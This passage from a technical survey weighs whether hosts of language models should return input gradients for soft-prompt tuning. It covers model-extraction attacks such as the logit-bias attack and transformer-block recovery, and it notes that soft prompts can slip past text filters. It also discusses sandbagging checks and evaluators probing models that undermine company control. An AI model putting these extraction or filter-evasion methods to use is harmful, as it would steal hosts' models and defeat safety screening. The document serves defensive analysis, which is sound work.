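With a host-run fine-tuning service, the developer can skip this search. The service can also give the accuracy of full fine-tuning, which had the highest average in Sun and colleagues' tests when prompts pretrained on MNLI are excluded.

However, the host sees the training data, usually including the labels. Frikha, Walha and colleagues (2025), in *ObfuscaTune*, give this as a reason why some companies won't use such services. The developer also depends on the host to keep the service running, and OpenAI is gradually closing its service.

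*Offsite tuning* is one way to keep the data private. The host sends the developer a compressed copy of the model, the developer trains adapters on the copy, and the host attaches them to the full model. Sending the copy gives away part of what the host wants to protect, and the method can reduce accuracy. In tests on GPT-2 XL, offsite tuning scored 19.9% on a set of general-knowledge questions, against 32.4% for ordinary fine-tuning, but it trailed by less than one point on two of the other three datasets.

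ObfuscaTune instead runs the tuning in the cloud, with part of the model inside protected hardware that even the machine's operator can't inspect. Most of the weights don't fit there, so the system disguises them. Inside the protected area it multiplies the data $X$ by a random matrix $R$ and the weights $W$ by its inverse. Ordinary processors can then do the heavy multiplication without seeing either original:

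$$(X^\top R)(R^{-1} W) = X^\top W$$

Only about 5% of GPT-2 XL's weights had to stay in the protected area, and accuracy was within a point of ordinary fine-tuning on all four datasets. Frikha and colleagues used a second graphics processor in place of the protected hardware, so these results confirm that the computation works but not that a real installation would be secure.

### Costs and accuracy compared

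| Approach | Queries while tuning | Training data the host sees | What the host must offer | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tuning with input gradients | Up to 2,000 steps on SST-2 | Texts, and often labels indirectly | Vector input and gradients | 63.5 on seven tasks with few examples |
| Black-Box Tuning | 8,000, each on all examples | Texts | Vector input and label scores | 73.0 on the same tasks |
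| Search using labels only | No count published | Texts | Vector input | 70.1 on the same tasks |
| GEPA | 1,839 to 7,051 runs | Texts, plus answers and feedback if the host also runs the rewriting model | Text output | 53.0 to 65.2 on GPT-4.1 Mini |
| Plain-language prompt from a local model | None | None, unless the prompt contains examples | Text output | 70.7 on TREC with DaVinci-003 |
| Host-run fine-tuning | None | Texts and labels | A tuning service | 78.9 on the same seven tasks |

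Only the scores on the seven tasks are comparable, and those come from RoBERTa-large with 16 examples per label. With so little data, gradients gave no advantage over a well-designed search. A developer with similarly little data who wants to use a current commercial model should probably start with GEPA or a similar method, since it works with the text interfaces that hosts already offer.

Gradients look more useful when there is a lot of labelled data. A gradient step on a batch of 32 complaints takes the host about as much compute as 64 forward passes and gives a slope for every number in the prompt. One round of CMA-ES on the same batch takes 640 forward passes and only ranks 20 guesses. The SST-5 results also suggest that gradients help more with more data, but Yang and colleagues compared soft prompts with TextGrad, not GEPA, which beat TextGrad by six points on GPT-4.1 Mini. A test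 of GEPA against gradient-trained vectors, on the same model and with thousands of examples, would better show what a developer gains from input gradients.

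## What returned gradients reveal about the model's weights

Gradients seem to help a developer most when there is a lot of labelled data, which is also when the host would return the most gradients. Every gradient depends on the weights, so someone who collects enough gradients might be able to reconstruct the model. *Model extraction* means recovering a hosted model's weights, or building a working copy of the model, from its answers.

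### What one gradient gives away

If a model is a single weighted sum, $w \cdot x$, with 4,096 inputs, someone who sees only its scores needs 4,096 of them to work out the weights, because each score is one number. The gradient of the score with respect to $x$ is $w$, so one gradient reveals all the weights.

Returning the gradient of a loss instead hides almost nothing. Suppose the model turns the score into a probability $p$ for the right label with the sigmoid function, and the loss is $-\log p$. Then

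$$\nabla_x L = -(1 - p)\, w$$

If the host also returns the loss, the developer can compute $p$ from it. A loss of 1.61 means $p$ is 0.2, so the gradient is −0.8 times the weights.

A transformer has far more weights, but the gradients returned for it are also larger. For a 100-vector prompt on T5-XXL, each gradient contains 409,600 numbers. Over the 30,000 steps that Lester and colleagues used, a host would return 12.3 billion numbers, slightly more than the model's 11 billion weights. That total doesn't show that the weights could be recovered. The prompt changes only a little at each step, so the gradients partly repeat one another, and each number depends on weights from all the layers. Still, a host that returned only the loss would send just 30,000 numbers over the same run.

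### A proof for two-layer networks

In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) studied this risk for services that explain their predictions. A common kind of explanation highlights the parts of an input that most affected the result, and the simplest way to find them is to compute the input gradient.

Their theorem concerns a network with $d$ inputs and one hidden layer of $h$ units:

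$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} w_i \max(A_i \cdot x,\, 0)$$

Here $A_i$ contains the weights going into unit $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight coming out of it. The main assumption is that the vectors $A_1, \dots, A_h$ are linearly independent, so that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. The theorem also assumes that each has length 1 and that no two are parallel, but anyone can rewrite the network to meet these conditions. Each query returns the output and the gradient for a chosen input. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the algorithm finds a network that gives the same output as the original for every input, using

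$$O\!\left(h \log \frac{h}{\delta}\right)$$

queries. The number of inputs doesn't affect this count.

The result depends on the function being piecewise linear. Hidden unit $i$ contributes $w_i A_i$ to the gradient when it is on and nothing when it is off, so the gradient stays constant until a unit switches, and then changes by that unit's $\pm w_i A_i$.

A network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden units has 78,500 weights. If each query returns only the output, which is one number, recovering the network takes tens of thousands of queries. With gradients, each query returns 785 numbers, so recovery would take at least about 100 queries. The theorem's query bound is within a logarithmic factor of that minimum.

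Milli and colleagues also tested a more general method on image classifiers, training a copy to match the original's gradients as well as its outputs. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a copy of a small convolutional network reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries with gradients, but needed 1,000 queries without them. When the queries used random noise instead of real images, 10 queries with gradients gave 84% accuracy, while 10,000 without gradients gave 71%.

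The advantage shrank as the models became more complex. Gradients cut the number of queries about a thousandfold for a one-layer network, a hundredfold for the convolutional network, and tenfold for VGG11 and ResNet-18, two larger image models. These experiments measured how well each copy did the task, which is a weaker test than comparing its weights with the original's.

### Obstacles in a deep transformer

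The theorem doesn't carry over directly to a language model. At most $d$ vectors of length $d$ can be linearly independent, so the theorem can't cover a hidden layer with more units than inputs. Hidden layers in transformers are usually wider than their input, often four times as wide. Milli and colleagues also left open whether their result extends even to networks with three layers.

Later researchers extended such attacks to deeper networks whose units switch on and off in the same way. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) explains that those attacks don't scale to production language models because these models accept only tokens, use other activation functions, contain attention and normalisation, are far larger, and return outputs of limited precision.

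Input-gradient access with vector input removes the first obstacle, because a developer can send any vector and doesn't have to estimate slopes from outputs. The other obstacles mostly remain. For example, a smooth activation function makes the gradient change gradually, so no sudden jump isolates one unit's weights.

### The last layer of production models

Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker can recover part of a production model without gradients. The last layer uses the matrix $W$ to turn the output vector $h$ into token scores. A model might have a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens but only 2,048 numbers in $h$. Its score vectors then all lie in a 2,048-dimensional space, and enough of them let the attacker find the length of $h$ and recover $W$ up to an unknown linear transformation.

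At the time, OpenAI's interface returned the probabilities of the top five tokens. It also had a setting called *logit bias*, which let users raise the scores of chosen tokens, so they could bring any token into the top five. With OpenAI's permission, the team tested five models:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
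| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. To protect the newer models' weights, the team didn't recover their last layers. It also deleted the data from the attack. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

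The last layer holds a small share of a model's weights, about 131 million in LLaMA-7B, or 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to other layers and no immediate practical consequence of knowing the last layer's weights. But the attack shows that a seemingly harmless setting can expose weights.

A gradient service could reopen this leak through the loss it returns. If developers can choose any token as the right answer, they can get that token's log-probability from the loss. Finding the model's width requires scores for more tokens than the width, so a host could prevent the leak by allowing only a few label words per task. This limit wouldn't affect most classification tasks, but it would rule out training a prompt to write free text.

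Letting developers compute the loss themselves is riskier than having the host compute it. Developers would receive the model's scores or output vectors and choose the gradient with respect to those outputs that starts the backward pass. By sending different gradients for the same prompt, they could learn how each score depends on the input, whereas a loss computed by the host reveals only one weighted combination of these dependencies.

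### Transformer blocks recovered from vector inputs

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured extraction from a transformer's input gradients. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) treats gradient-based extraction as a separate class of attack. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday's *SoK* (2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations of a model's predictions, 13 of them on extraction. Its main examples of extraction from raw gradients are the work of Milli and colleagues and a later attack, both on image classifiers. The later attack needed 2.5 million queries for a result that took 20 million without gradients.

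The closest evidence on transformers comes from attacks in which the attacker sends chosen vectors and sees only the outputs. In *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026) proved that about $d^2$ queries, where $d$ is the length of each vector, are enough to exactly recover a single attention head whose output is one number. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, that is about 17 million queries. Fewer are enough if the head's weight matrix has low rank, as is common in practice.

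With several heads, different sets of weights can produce exactly the same outputs, so nobody can tell from the outputs which set the host uses. This doesn't protect the host much, because any of those sets is enough to make a working copy. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) recovers a standard form of the weights in this case and extends the method to a simple one-layer transformer.

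Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, went further and recovered complete blocks, including attention, normalisation and the feed-forward network. The largest had about a million weights and eight heads. All 72 runs succeeded. On the largest blocks, the attack needed 0.26 to 0.47 queries per weight. Each query returned a vector of 256 numbers, so the attack received 67 to 120 numbers per weight. A prompt-tuning run on T5-XXL would return only about one number per weight, and its inputs would be chosen to improve the prompt rather than to expose the model.

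These blocks were also much easier targets than a hosted model. Their weights were random, they used no information about word order, and the attacker saw the block's output vector directly. In a hosted model, dozens more layers would process that vector before any output reached the user. Zheng and colleagues mention work from November 2026 on several layers at once, but it covered only small artificial models and relied on very precise outputs.

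Nobody knows how much gradients would speed up such attacks. To find out, researchers would have to give the same attacker the same number of queries with and without gradients. Oksuz and colleagues say many studies of explanations fail to make this comparison cleanly.

### Whether vector inputs open a new channel

Yang and colleagues want hosts to accept vectors, and argue that this would give attackers no new way to observe a model. They assume an attacker who sees only the model's outputs, not gradients. Input-gradient access adds a new and much larger kind of output, so their argument does not cover its safety.

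Even for vector input alone, the argument is only partly convincing. An answer to a vector prompt can't carry more information than an answer to a text prompt, since both have the same form. But vectors let an attacker test the model at many more points. Two models could give identical answers to every text and still differ on vectors that match no token. In the LLaMA-7B experiment by Petrov and colleagues, single vectors produced nearly twice as many different continuations as all the one-token text prompts. This shows that a short vector prompt can produce more continuations than a text prompt of the same length, but it doesn't prove that vectors reveal anything text can't, since longer texts might produce the extra continuations.

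A user who can send vectors can also measure slopes by changing one number slightly and seeing how the probabilities change. The smallest change to a text prompt replaces a whole token, which is too coarse for this. Milli and colleagues showed that measuring slopes this way can recover their two-layer network without gradients, in about $d$ times as many queries. An interface that accepts vectors and returns precise probabilities therefore reveals much of what gradients would, but takes more queries. If it returns only text, small changes in the probabilities are much harder to detect.

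Yang and colleagues call vector and text prompts "risk-equivalent" under comparable access, although they accept that vectors may make exploring a model's behaviour more efficient and say they have no formal proof that the risks are equal. But efficiency is too important to set aside, because prices and query limits protect a model only by making extraction slow or expensive.

### Rounding and noise

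*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists preventing model theft among the field's unsolved problems and notes that broad access to AI systems can conflict with keeping them secure. A host could make its gradients less informative, but none of the extraction studies above measured how this would affect prompt tuning, so the drawbacks for developers described below are estimates.

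Ordinary rounding offers little protection. When Zheng and colleagues ran their target blocks in 16-bit arithmetic, the copies' outputs differed from the originals' by at most 0.11% in one common format and 0.82% in another. The recovered weights were less accurate. In one small block, the worst hidden unit was off by 8.9%, but the copy's outputs were still within about 0.5%. Rounding may protect gradients even less than outputs, because it can hide the small difference between two nearly equal outputs, while a gradient gives the slope directly and loses only its last digits. Developers would hardly notice 16-bit gradients, since models often train at that precision.

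A host could go further and return only the sign of each slope. In the 4,096-input example, this would reveal which weights are positive but not how large they are. Developers could still train by moving every number a small fixed distance in the right direction, though probably less smoothly. Returning only signs would not rule out extraction. Bhattamishra and colleagues showed that, under stronger assumptions, even yes-or-no answers are enough to approximate a single attention head.

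Random noise should hinder an attacker who needs exact slopes more than it hinders a developer. If the host adds noise as large as a typical slope, the noisy gradient for a prompt with thousands of numbers points about 45 degrees away from the true one, so small steps still lower the loss on average. An attacker who wanted each slope to within 1% of its typical size would have to average about 10,000 replies.

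Noise probably gives less protection against an approximate copy, because training the copy on many replies averages the noise out. In one image study that Oksuz and colleagues review, simple changes to the explanations altered the copy's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points. Milli and colleagues found that returning SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients at several points around the input, leaked practically as much as returning the plain gradient.

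### Query limits and smaller replies

A limit on queries is simple, but Carlini and colleagues point out several drawbacks. The host has to record each user's queries, and one attacker can open many accounts. Catching such an attacker requires comparing queries across customers, which creates privacy risks. Software that looks for suspicious queries is often easy to fool. Limits would also affect honest developers, since a long training run makes tens of thousands of requests.

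Making each reply smaller may work better. The table shows how much data a host would return for a prompt on T5-XXL, with 30,000 steps in every case:

| What the host returns | Data per step | Data over the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient for 100 vectors, 32-bit | 1.6 MB | 49 GB |
| Gradient for 100 vectors, 16-bit | 0.8 MB | 25 GB |
| Signs only, for 100 vectors | 51 KB | 1.5 GB |
| Gradient for one vector, 32-bit | 16 KB | 0.5 GB |
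| Slopes in 500 fixed directions, 32-bit | 2 KB | 0.06 GB |

T5-XXL would take up about 5.5 GB even at four bits per weight. The replies in the last three rows are smaller than that, so no analysis of them could recover the whole model at that precision. This limit applies only to exact recovery from a single run. Several accounts could combine their replies, and a rough copy, or a copy of just one skill, could need much less data.

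For a very large model, limiting prompt length is probably the restriction that would hinder developers least, since T5-XXL did well with a single prompt vector. On smaller models, the same limit would noticeably reduce accuracy.

The last row borrows the formula $P = P_0 + Az$ from Black-Box Tuning, in which only the 500 numbers in $z$ change. Treating $P$ and $z$ as single long vectors, a host could keep the matrix $A$ fixed and return only

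$$\nabla_z L = A^\top \nabla_P L$$

If the host also accepted only $z$ as input, a developer could explore the model only along those 500 directions. The host would need to give every account the same $A$ and $P_0$ to stop people from combining results across accounts to explore more of the model.

Prompt tuning would work as before within this smaller space, and a P-tuning encoder could produce $z$ in place of the prompt vectors. AutoPrompt would not work, because it needs gradients in the word-embedding space. Black-Box Tuning did well with 500 directions and very little data, but the restriction might reduce accuracy more with thousands of examples.

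## Misuse, server security and limits on who gets gradients

A host still has to decide who may use its gradients even if they are too small or too noisy for model extraction, because people can misuse a model without copying it. Casper and colleagues argue that methods with access to gradients and other internals are more efficient and reliable at finding inputs that make a model misbehave than methods that use only its answers. Soft prompts can evade filters that scan prompts for forbidden requests, because they contain no words. A server that accepts vectors also needs extra code, which can have security flaws.

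### How well anyone can read a soft prompt

The real tokens nearest to a trained prompt's vectors need not reflect what the prompt does, although Lester and colleagues found that they often look sensible. *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (Ramati, Gottesman and Geva, 2025) cites a 2022 finding by Khashabi and colleagues that a soft prompt can work well while its nearest words are arbitrary or contradict the task. A host that screened prompts by their nearest words could therefore approve one that does something different from what those words suggest.

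Ramati and colleagues get the model to write a description of the prompt instead. Their method, InSPEcT, has three steps:

1. Run the model on the soft prompt and save the vectors that one layer produces at each position.
2. Start a second run on a text that lists several unrelated tasks with their labels, such as sorting user feedback into bug reports, feature requests and compliments. The text ends in a row of placeholders.
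3. Replace the placeholders' vectors at a chosen layer with the saved ones, and let the model continue the text.

For a 14-vector prompt trained on SST-2 with Llama 2 7B, one description was "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". The best descriptions named every label and shared most of their words with the researchers' prepared descriptions. The listed tasks mainly set the format. When Ramati and colleagues replaced them with empty or nonsensical text, the model still named relevant labels.

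Descriptions were better for longer prompts and for prompts that performed well on their task. On TREC, the prompts had low accuracy and the descriptions were poor, so the paper leaves that task out of its results.

InSPEcT can also reveal misleading patterns that a prompt has learned. In SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for natural language inference, some words happen to occur more often with one label than with the others. Ramati and colleagues trained ten prompts on SNLI and asked the model which features it used to choose a label. When an answer contained these words, the model tended to predict the associated label too often. Prompts whose answers lacked the words showed no such bias on average. A developer could use this to catch such a pattern before it causes errors on real complaints.

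Screening prompts for misuse is harder. All of these tasks sort texts into known categories, so Ramati and colleagues could compare each description with the right answer. A host wouldn't know the right answer for a customer's prompt, and the customer might have trained the prompt to be hard to describe.

*Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026) suggests that the way a prompt is trained affects how easily a model can describe it. Four vectors were trained for Google's Gemma 3 4B to imitate the instruction "Be concise." Placed before the user's message in the usual way, they closed 97% of the gap between the model's predictions with and without the instruction. But their nearest tokens included "London" and a Korean word for "became", and when asked what the prompt meant, the model gave mostly vague answers, such as "Rewrite." When a prompt was trained to produce Spanish replies,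 the model's explanations of it also came out in Spanish, because the prompt affected them too.

The results were much clearer when the vectors were trained inside short phrases such as "Be ____" and "You should ____". The conciseness prompt then closed 99% of the gap, and the model described it as "Be concise." For the Spanish prompt it wrote "Please respond in Spanish." A host that assembles the input itself could put such phrases around every developer's vectors.

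A third test shows why a host should be careful with these descriptions. It used a brooding literary style produced by altering the model's internal activations, so there was no written instruction to recover. The model's descriptions of the framed prompt included "Emulate J.G. Ballard", which is plausible, and an instruction to speak for "Iaeb Jagthos", who seems not to exist. The framed prompt also imitated the style less closely, closing 66% of the gap compared with 76% for the ordinary one. This preliminary study tested three behaviours on one small model, and none of the prompts was designed to deceive.

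### Security flaws in vLLM's vector input

vLLM, an open-source program for running language models on servers, already offers vector input. According to vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, the operator turns it on with a setting, and users then send their vectors as an encoded PyTorch tensor with one row for each token position. In a chat request, vectors can appear anywhere among the words of a message, and the server adds the markers that show who is speaking. In a plain completion request, the user has to supply everything, including the system prompt and the markers. The chat format therefore leaves the host more control over the structure of a conversation.

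The page warns that vectors of the wrong shape may crash the program and tells operators to enable the feature only for trusted users. The warning is justified. In November 2025, NIST's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, described a flaw that could let a malformed tensor crash the server and might let an attacker run code on it.

The flaw involved *sparse* tensors, which save space by listing only the nonzero entries and their positions. To turn one into an ordinary table, the server writes each value at its listed position. If that position is outside the table, the server overwrites memory that may hold something else. PyTorch can check the positions first, but the check is off by default to save time, and vLLM had not turned it on.

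The first fix only disabled vector input by default. As OSV's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026) explains, an operator who turned it back on was still exposed until version 0.13.0 added the missing check. Later versions had further problems:

| Record published | Affected versions | Problem | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 0.10.2 to before 0.11.1 | Malformed sparse tensors could corrupt memory | 0.11.1, by disabling the feature by default |
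| January 2026 | 0.10.2 to before 0.13.0 | The same flaw remained when operators enabled the feature | 0.13.0 |
| July 2026 | 0.12.0 to before 0.24.0 | A request containing only vectors crashed the server with some models | 0.24.0 |
| August 2026 | 0.20.2rc0 to before 0.26.0 | Simultaneous requests could bypass the tensor check | 0.26.0 |

The July flaw, described in OSV's *CVE-2026-55514* (2026), affected models that use M-RoPE, a way of encoding position common in models that handle images as well as text. A request with vectors and no text violated an assumption in the code and shut down the whole server, even when the data was well formed.

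The August flaw was in the protection against the original flaw. *CVE-2026-73557* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute INCIBE, explains that PyTorch's check is a single setting for the whole process. vLLM turned the check on before converting a tensor, then restored the earlier setting. When several requests ran at once, one could turn the check off while another still needed it.

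The danger of the original flaw depends on whether an attacker could actually use it to run code, which the records mention only as a possibility. The January advisory rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10, assuming that an attacker could read and alter data. NIST counted only loss of service when it rated the remaining flaw in June, in *CVE-2026-56340* (2026). Even a crash is serious for a commercial host, because one server usually handles requests from many customers at once.

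A host could avoid the sparse-tensor flaws by not accepting PyTorch tensors. A soft prompt is a block of numbers of known size, such as 100 rows of 4,096, so the server could accept a plain list of numbers and reject any list of the wrong length. This would not have prevented the July crash, which came from code written on the assumption that every request contains tokens. A gradient service would also need separately tested code for the backward pass.

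### Why auditors want gradients

Methods that help people misuse a model can also help auditors find its faults first. Casper and colleagues compare testing a model only through its answers to evaluating software without reading or changing its source code. Auditors working this way have to guess which inputs matter, because there are too many to try them all, and they can't test the model separately from the filters around it. A company that knows the test questions could also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

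Auditors with gradients can search for failures directly instead of guessing. Withstanding this stronger search is better evidence that a model is safe, and any failures the auditors find can be added to its training data.

Companies have disputed the need for such access. In 2021, while lobbying on a draft of the EU's AI Act, Google said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system, such as testing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. Input gradients would partly avoid the dispute, because a host can return them without showing anyone the code or weights.

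Gradients would not meet all of an auditor's needs. In Casper and colleagues' summary of methods, they are enough for some searches for failures, but studying a model's internal mechanisms requires activations or weights, and looking for dormant abilities requires fine-tuning access. Auditors also need what Casper and colleagues call *outside-the-box* access, meaning documents, training data and the company's own test results. Gradients can't show, for example, that a company ignored a warning from its own staff.

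### Soft prompts as a measure of hidden abilities

If a model fails a test, it may lack the ability, or the tester may not have found the right prompt. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, proposes training a soft prompt for the behaviour in question and counting how many vectors it needs. Nordby calls this number the *conditional distance* between the model and the behaviour:

$$C(M, D, T) = \min\{\, n : L(M, D, n) \le T \,\}$$

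Here $L(M, D, n)$ is the loss of model $M$ on task data $D$ with a trained prompt of $n$ vectors, and $T$ is the highest loss that counts as success. The behaviour is easy to draw out if one vector is enough, and the model may be unable to do it if no number works. When $T$ has no obvious value, Nordby looks for the prompt length beyond which extra vectors hardly lower the loss.

The method leaves the weights unchanged because LoRA might teach the model something new, which would defeat the purpose of measuring what it can already do. Prompts carry less of this risk, since Petrov and colleagues found that they mainly bring out skills a model already has.

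Nordby tested the idea on small Pythia models. In one task, the model had to keep repeating a string of five tokens. The table shows the loss:

| Prompt vectors | 70 million weights | 160 million weights | 410 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.6 | 17.7 | 17.3 |
| 1 | 5.22 | 3.39 | 2.24 |
| 4 | 1.69 | 1.66 | 1.56 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.579 | 1.40 |
| 64 | 0.32 | 0.0087 | 0.0236 |

The larger models generally needed fewer vectors to reach a given loss. But with 16 vectors, the largest model did much worse than the middle one, probably because of how its prompt was trained rather than a lack of ability. Nordby trained all the prompts with the same settings and acknowledges that the result depends on the optimiser.

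Another task works as a check for *sandbagging*, when a model performs worse than it could. Nordby trained prompts to improve the models' predictions of ordinary text, the task they were originally trained on. A large improvement would have suggested sandbagging, but none appeared. On text from its original training data, the 410-million-weight model had a loss of 2.64 without a prompt and 2.66 with one.

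An auditor who finds no working prompt has only weak evidence that the model lacks an ability, because prompt tuning often fails for ordinary reasons, as it did for Belanec and colleagues on Llama 3. Nordby argues that a model can't hide its abilities from this method because gradient descent built them, but that seems too strong.

Counting vectors may also become less informative as models grow. On T5-XXL, a single vector was enough for strong results on SuperGLUE, so many behaviours could get the same score of one. An auditor could get a finer scale by restricting the prompt to a few hundred directions, as Black-Box Tuning does, and counting directions instead.

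Nordby presents the method as resistant to misuse because outsiders can't train soft prompts by gradient descent unless the host provides a way. The proposal is therefore mainly for AI companies and approved outside evaluators. Input-gradient access would let outsiders do this training, so offering it to everyone would remove the protection Nordby relies on.

### Gradients in proposals for evaluator access

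Researchers who want evaluators to have more access disagree about how sensitive gradients are. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, place gradient analysis at "grey to light-grey-box", between seeing only outputs and having full access. They suggest using it to look for backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model behave abnormally, and to see which parts of an input most affect a decision. If a person's gender or race is repeatedly among those parts, the model may be discriminating.

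A year later, Charnock and colleagues, including Tlaie, classified gradients as white-box access. Part of the confusion may come from the word "gradients", which in Tlaie and Farrell's definition covers gradients with respect to both inputs and parameters. A separate category for input gradients would let a company offer them to evaluators without agreeing to the rest of white-box access.

The label could matter in Europe, where the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI says that outside evaluators should get "appropriate" access, which may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these three standards to black-box, grey-box and white-box access. On their reading, a company could meet the first two without giving anyone gradients. They suggest white-box access for models with a sudden jump in abilities, or when a release decision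 depends on the evaluation.

Both papers recommend combining technical, physical and legal protection. Charnock and colleagues favour an interface that runs an evaluator's analysis without releasing the weights, much as NDIF does. They also suggest accounts that expire automatically, records of every operation, confidentiality agreements and background checks. Tlaie and Farrell consider evaluations on the company's premises the best format, but in early 2025 they thought them unfeasible. For remote work they discuss *secure enclaves*, the kind of protected hardware that ObfuscaTune relies on. Charnock and colleagues think such tools still need to be more efficient for large models.

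Evaluators themselves may leak what they learn, and those who work for several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues judge these risks manageable because other industries handle similar ones, but the protections take staff time that a company may not have.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI arranged for outside assessors to work inside the company. It is unclear whether either arrangement includes gradients.

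Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said in September that there were no standards yet for what information embedded evaluators should be able to access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. Dmytro Sizov (2026) reports for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA that the team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. If those assessors can compute gradients, METR's team probably can too.

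The public may still not see the evidence. Anthropic can't block METR's reports, but it can remove certain kinds of information, including details of model architecture. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removal and still publish its main conclusions.

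OpenAI's pilot seems narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) and provides for a secure on-site environment. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

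The published plans of two of the assessors don't obviously depend on gradients. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviours such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which a team of six, working under "scoped rules of access", will investigate whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. Goodfire, which specialises in studying the internals of models, seems to have the most use for gradients.

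These arrangements mainly address a different weakness of outside testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release comes too late, because some of the worst risks arise while the company is using the model internally. Much also depends on the company's own monitoring and procedures, which gradients would not reveal. The two kinds of access complement each other, and an assessor could have one without the other.

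Apollo Research secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Casper and colleagues consider such openness necessary for interpreting any audit. If the assessors report which tools they had, readers can tell whether those included gradients.

### Safeguards for a wider gradient service

Ordinary developers can't work inside the host's offices, so a host that wants to sell gradient access needs other protections.

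| Safeguard | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted users | Reduces misuse, extraction and attacks on the server | Excludes developers with no track record, and an approved user can still cause harm |
| Logging | Helps trace misuse afterwards | Logged vectors are hard to interpret, and logs contain customers' data |
| Query limits | Slow down extraction | Training a short prompt may need few queries |
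| Secure environment | Keeps gradients and prompts from leaving | Developers can't tune prompts on their own machines |
| Output checks | Work on answers to both text and vectors | Don't prevent extraction or server crashes |

There is little evidence on how well these measures would work together in a real service. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 120 studies of the security of hosted models, including 50 on defences. Researchers tested the defences on commercial services less than half as often as they tested attacks. Only 13.3% of the studies concerned whether customers get the service they pay for, whether it stays available at a reasonable cost, or whether anyone can be held accountable. None of the review's six types of attacker is a user who receives gradients.

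Of the five safeguards, output checks deal most directly with unreadable prompts, because the host can still read the answers. They are especially effective for classification. If the host ignores the scores of all tokens except those needed for "urgent" and "not urgent", the complaint-sorting prompt can produce only those two answers and has little potential for misuse. For a prompt that produces free text, the host would have to check every answer, which takes more work and will sometimes miss a harmful answer or block a harmless one.

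A host that computes the loss itself sees the target answers as ordinary text, so it can also check what a developer is training for and refuse a job whose targets break its rules. It cannot do this if the developer computes the loss locally, so a host may have to choose between screening training jobs and keeping labels private.

The host could also separate training from everyday use. A training step returns a loss and gradients but no written answer. When training ends, the host could run the finished prompt on a standard set of requests, check the answers, and store the prompt under a name. The developer would then send that name with ordinary text instead of vectors. Text filters could read everything in the request except the stored prompt, and only users with an active training job could reach the code that accepts vectors.

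Misuse would still be possible. A prompt could pass the standard requests and still produce bad outputs on others, so the host would need to keep checking outputs. AutoPrompt's text prompts also fall outside the scheme. Filters can at least scan them, although a filter built for normal sentences may not work well on such odd strings.
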